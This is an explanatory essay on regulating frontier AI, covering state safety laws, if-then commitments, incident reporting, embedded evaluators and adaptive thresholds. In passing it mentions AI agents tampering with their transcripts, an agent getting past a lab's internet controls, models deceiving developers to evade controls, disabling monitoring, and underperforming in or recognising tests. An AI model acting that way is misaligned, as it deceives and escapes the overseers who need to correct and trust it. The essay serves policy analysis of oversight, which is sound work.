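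Congress also has to decide whether federal law should override state laws. Developers reasonably complain about having to follow several sets of rules. But if Congress overrode state requirements before its own took effect, regulation would lag further behind the technology. Illinois offers one solution by letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules require incident reports and audits that are at least as strict.

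### If-then commitments

Company safety frameworks consist largely of *if-then commitments*, promises to apply a stated safeguard once a stated capability or event appears. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without strong filters. Such commitments allow people who disagree about whether a danger will ever arise to agree on what to do if it does. They also postpone most of the burden until the capability appears, if it ever does.

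The trigger must be set well below the dangerous level of ability, because safeguards take time to build. If a dangerous ability doubles every d months, a developer tests for it every I months, and the safeguards take T months to prepare, the trigger must be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^((T + I)/d). With a doubling time of four months, tests every four months and eight months of preparation, the developer has to act at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months instead, the developer can wait until it reaches about a third of that level. A developer that overestimates the doubling time, or whose model performs below its ability in tests, will start too late.

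OpenAI's framework has two levels for dangerous abilities. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it applied the Critical category for the first time, to Astra. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers but reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

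This is a fairly good example of an if-then commitment working. It applied inside the laboratory, and OpenAI acted on suspicion without waiting for proof. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. The company's other pauses in 2026 followed incidents. It stopped some training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and stopped more in September, after an agent got past its internet controls.

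Anthropic's promise failed in a different way. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the problem Musk described to the governors in 2017. A company is most tempted to drop a promise to pause when its competitors are close, which is also when keeping the promise would do the most good.

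SB 53 was already in force, but it did little to prevent such a change. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so California can enforce a commitment only while it remains in that framework. The developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Legislators can fix this by writing both the "if" and the "then" themselves. Elizabeth Dole's 1984 airbag rule worked this way. It depended on how much of the population lived in states with suitable seat-belt laws, which anyone could check, and no carmaker could change the rule's terms. A comparable rule for AI is harder to write because a model's ability to plan an attack is much harder to measure than the size of a population.

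### Incident reporting

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so they are mainly a way to learn from a first harm before a larger one occurs. The event that triggers a report seems easier to measure than a hidden ability, but the three states have defined it so narrowly that the best-known incident of 2026 may not have counted.

All three laws count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model, but each counts only if it results in death or injury. The third is a catastrophic risk that materialises and causes harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

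The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and nobody has suggested that it did $1 billion of damage. The agents' attempts to tamper with their transcripts might count as deception, but a lawyer for the developer could argue that these attempts did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law is therefore clearest about incidents that have already killed people, although warnings are most useful before anyone dies.

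A report would not necessarily reach the victim, either. Developers report to state officials, and all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. In the Medicare case, a report to California would have helped the Australian government only if OpenAI had noticed the incident and decided it qualified, and an official had then passed the report on. The public gets an annual summary without names, and California's first is due in January 2027.

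These duties extend to research inside the laboratory. California's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and the regular summaries cover risks from internal use. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and it largely chooses how to make them.

Enforcement is difficult because officials cannot fine a company for hiding an incident they don't know about. The states partly address this by protecting whistleblowers. SB 53's main protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, though other staff have some protection under general California law. An engineer who notices something strange in a log may well have only the general protection.

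The simplest improvement would be to broaden the definition. A state could require reports of any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers, and of any serious attempt by a model to disable monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. American pilots have sent reports of near misses to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. AI developers would send in more false alarms under such a system, but reading a false alarm is a much smaller problem than missing a real one.

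### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* could examine models and research months before release. Of the four designs, this one gives outsiders the most access to a lab's work. It also depends little on a trigger, because the evaluators are already there when something goes wrong.

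Outside inspection is compulsory in nuclear power. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power stations. They work for the government and can go almost anywhere on the site, and the commission can shut the reactor down. AI evaluators have much less power. A company that invites them can limit what they see or ask them to leave. It can also delete their evidence from published reports, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in October.

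Even a legal right of access doesn't ensure that inspectors will recognize a danger in time. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase, but they didn't identify dangerous positions held by traders in its London office soon enough. The traders lost about $6 billion on those positions. AI evaluators would have far more material to check.

Illinois's audit requirement is the nearest legal equivalent. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor with expertise in frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

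The audit checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An auditor that wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Federal licensing would reduce that problem, because a lenient auditor could lose its licence and, with it, its whole business. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create such licences, and a Virginia law that requires state officials to study the idea.

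### Adaptive rules

If nobody can write a lasting rule for a technology that changes this fast, legislators can at least plan to revise the rules they write. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends planned revision as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. It adds that companies react to rules, sometimes by finding ways around them. Under the state laws, a developer must publish a report when it releases a model to outsiders, so a company that wants to avoid publicity could keep its best model for internal research.

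A scheduled review has the clearest trigger, a date, but its effect depends on who has the power to act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Suppose a new danger appears just after one review, officials report it a year later, and the legislature takes another year to respond. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in those two years. New York's new AI office can write rules and add reporting requirements itself. If it noticed the same danger at once and took six months to act, the time horizon would grow less than threefold.

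Revising rules faster means less democratic control. Verfassungsblog discusses a proposal to let the European Commission change the list of high-risk uses without a full new law, and acknowledges that this would take decisions away from the institutions that give EU law its democratic legitimacy. Parliament and the national governments could still object to each change. That seems a reasonable compromise for technical details, but less reasonable for a decision to halt an industry.

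Regular revision also gives lobbyists regular opportunities to influence the rules. The EU's 2026 amendments both tightened the rules on abusive images and postponed those for high-risk systems. One safeguard is to keep existing protections in force unless officials publish a reason for relaxing them, so that a missed deadline does not weaken the rules. The EU's high-risk rules lacked this safeguard in practice because they depended on standards that did not yet exist.

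### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

Critics of early AI rules object that any number in a law will soon be wrong. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a good example. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that needed 10^26 operations in September 2025, when SB 53 became law, would need about a ninth as many two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model that the law doesn't cover. The California Legislature foresaw this and wrote in the act that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

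The objection is correct about the number, but it doesn't show that legislators should do without a threshold. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so it can tell whether the law will apply, and outsiders can partly check its claims against the chips it has bought or rented. A test of dangerous abilities is more relevant to safety, but it can be run only after the model exists, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The two measures work better together, when the law requires testing above a certain amount of computing power and bases the required safeguards on the results.

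A law can also allow for its thresholds becoming outdated. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations, and it can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. This makes the rules less predictable, but only for companies whose models are unusually capable for the amount of computation used to train them.

A threshold needs to be more accurate when crossing it has stricter consequences. If developers only have to write a report, wrongly including a harmless model wastes a few weeks of staff time, so legislators can set the threshold low. A mistake is far more serious when it halts development, and present tests are not accurate enough to make such mistakes rare.
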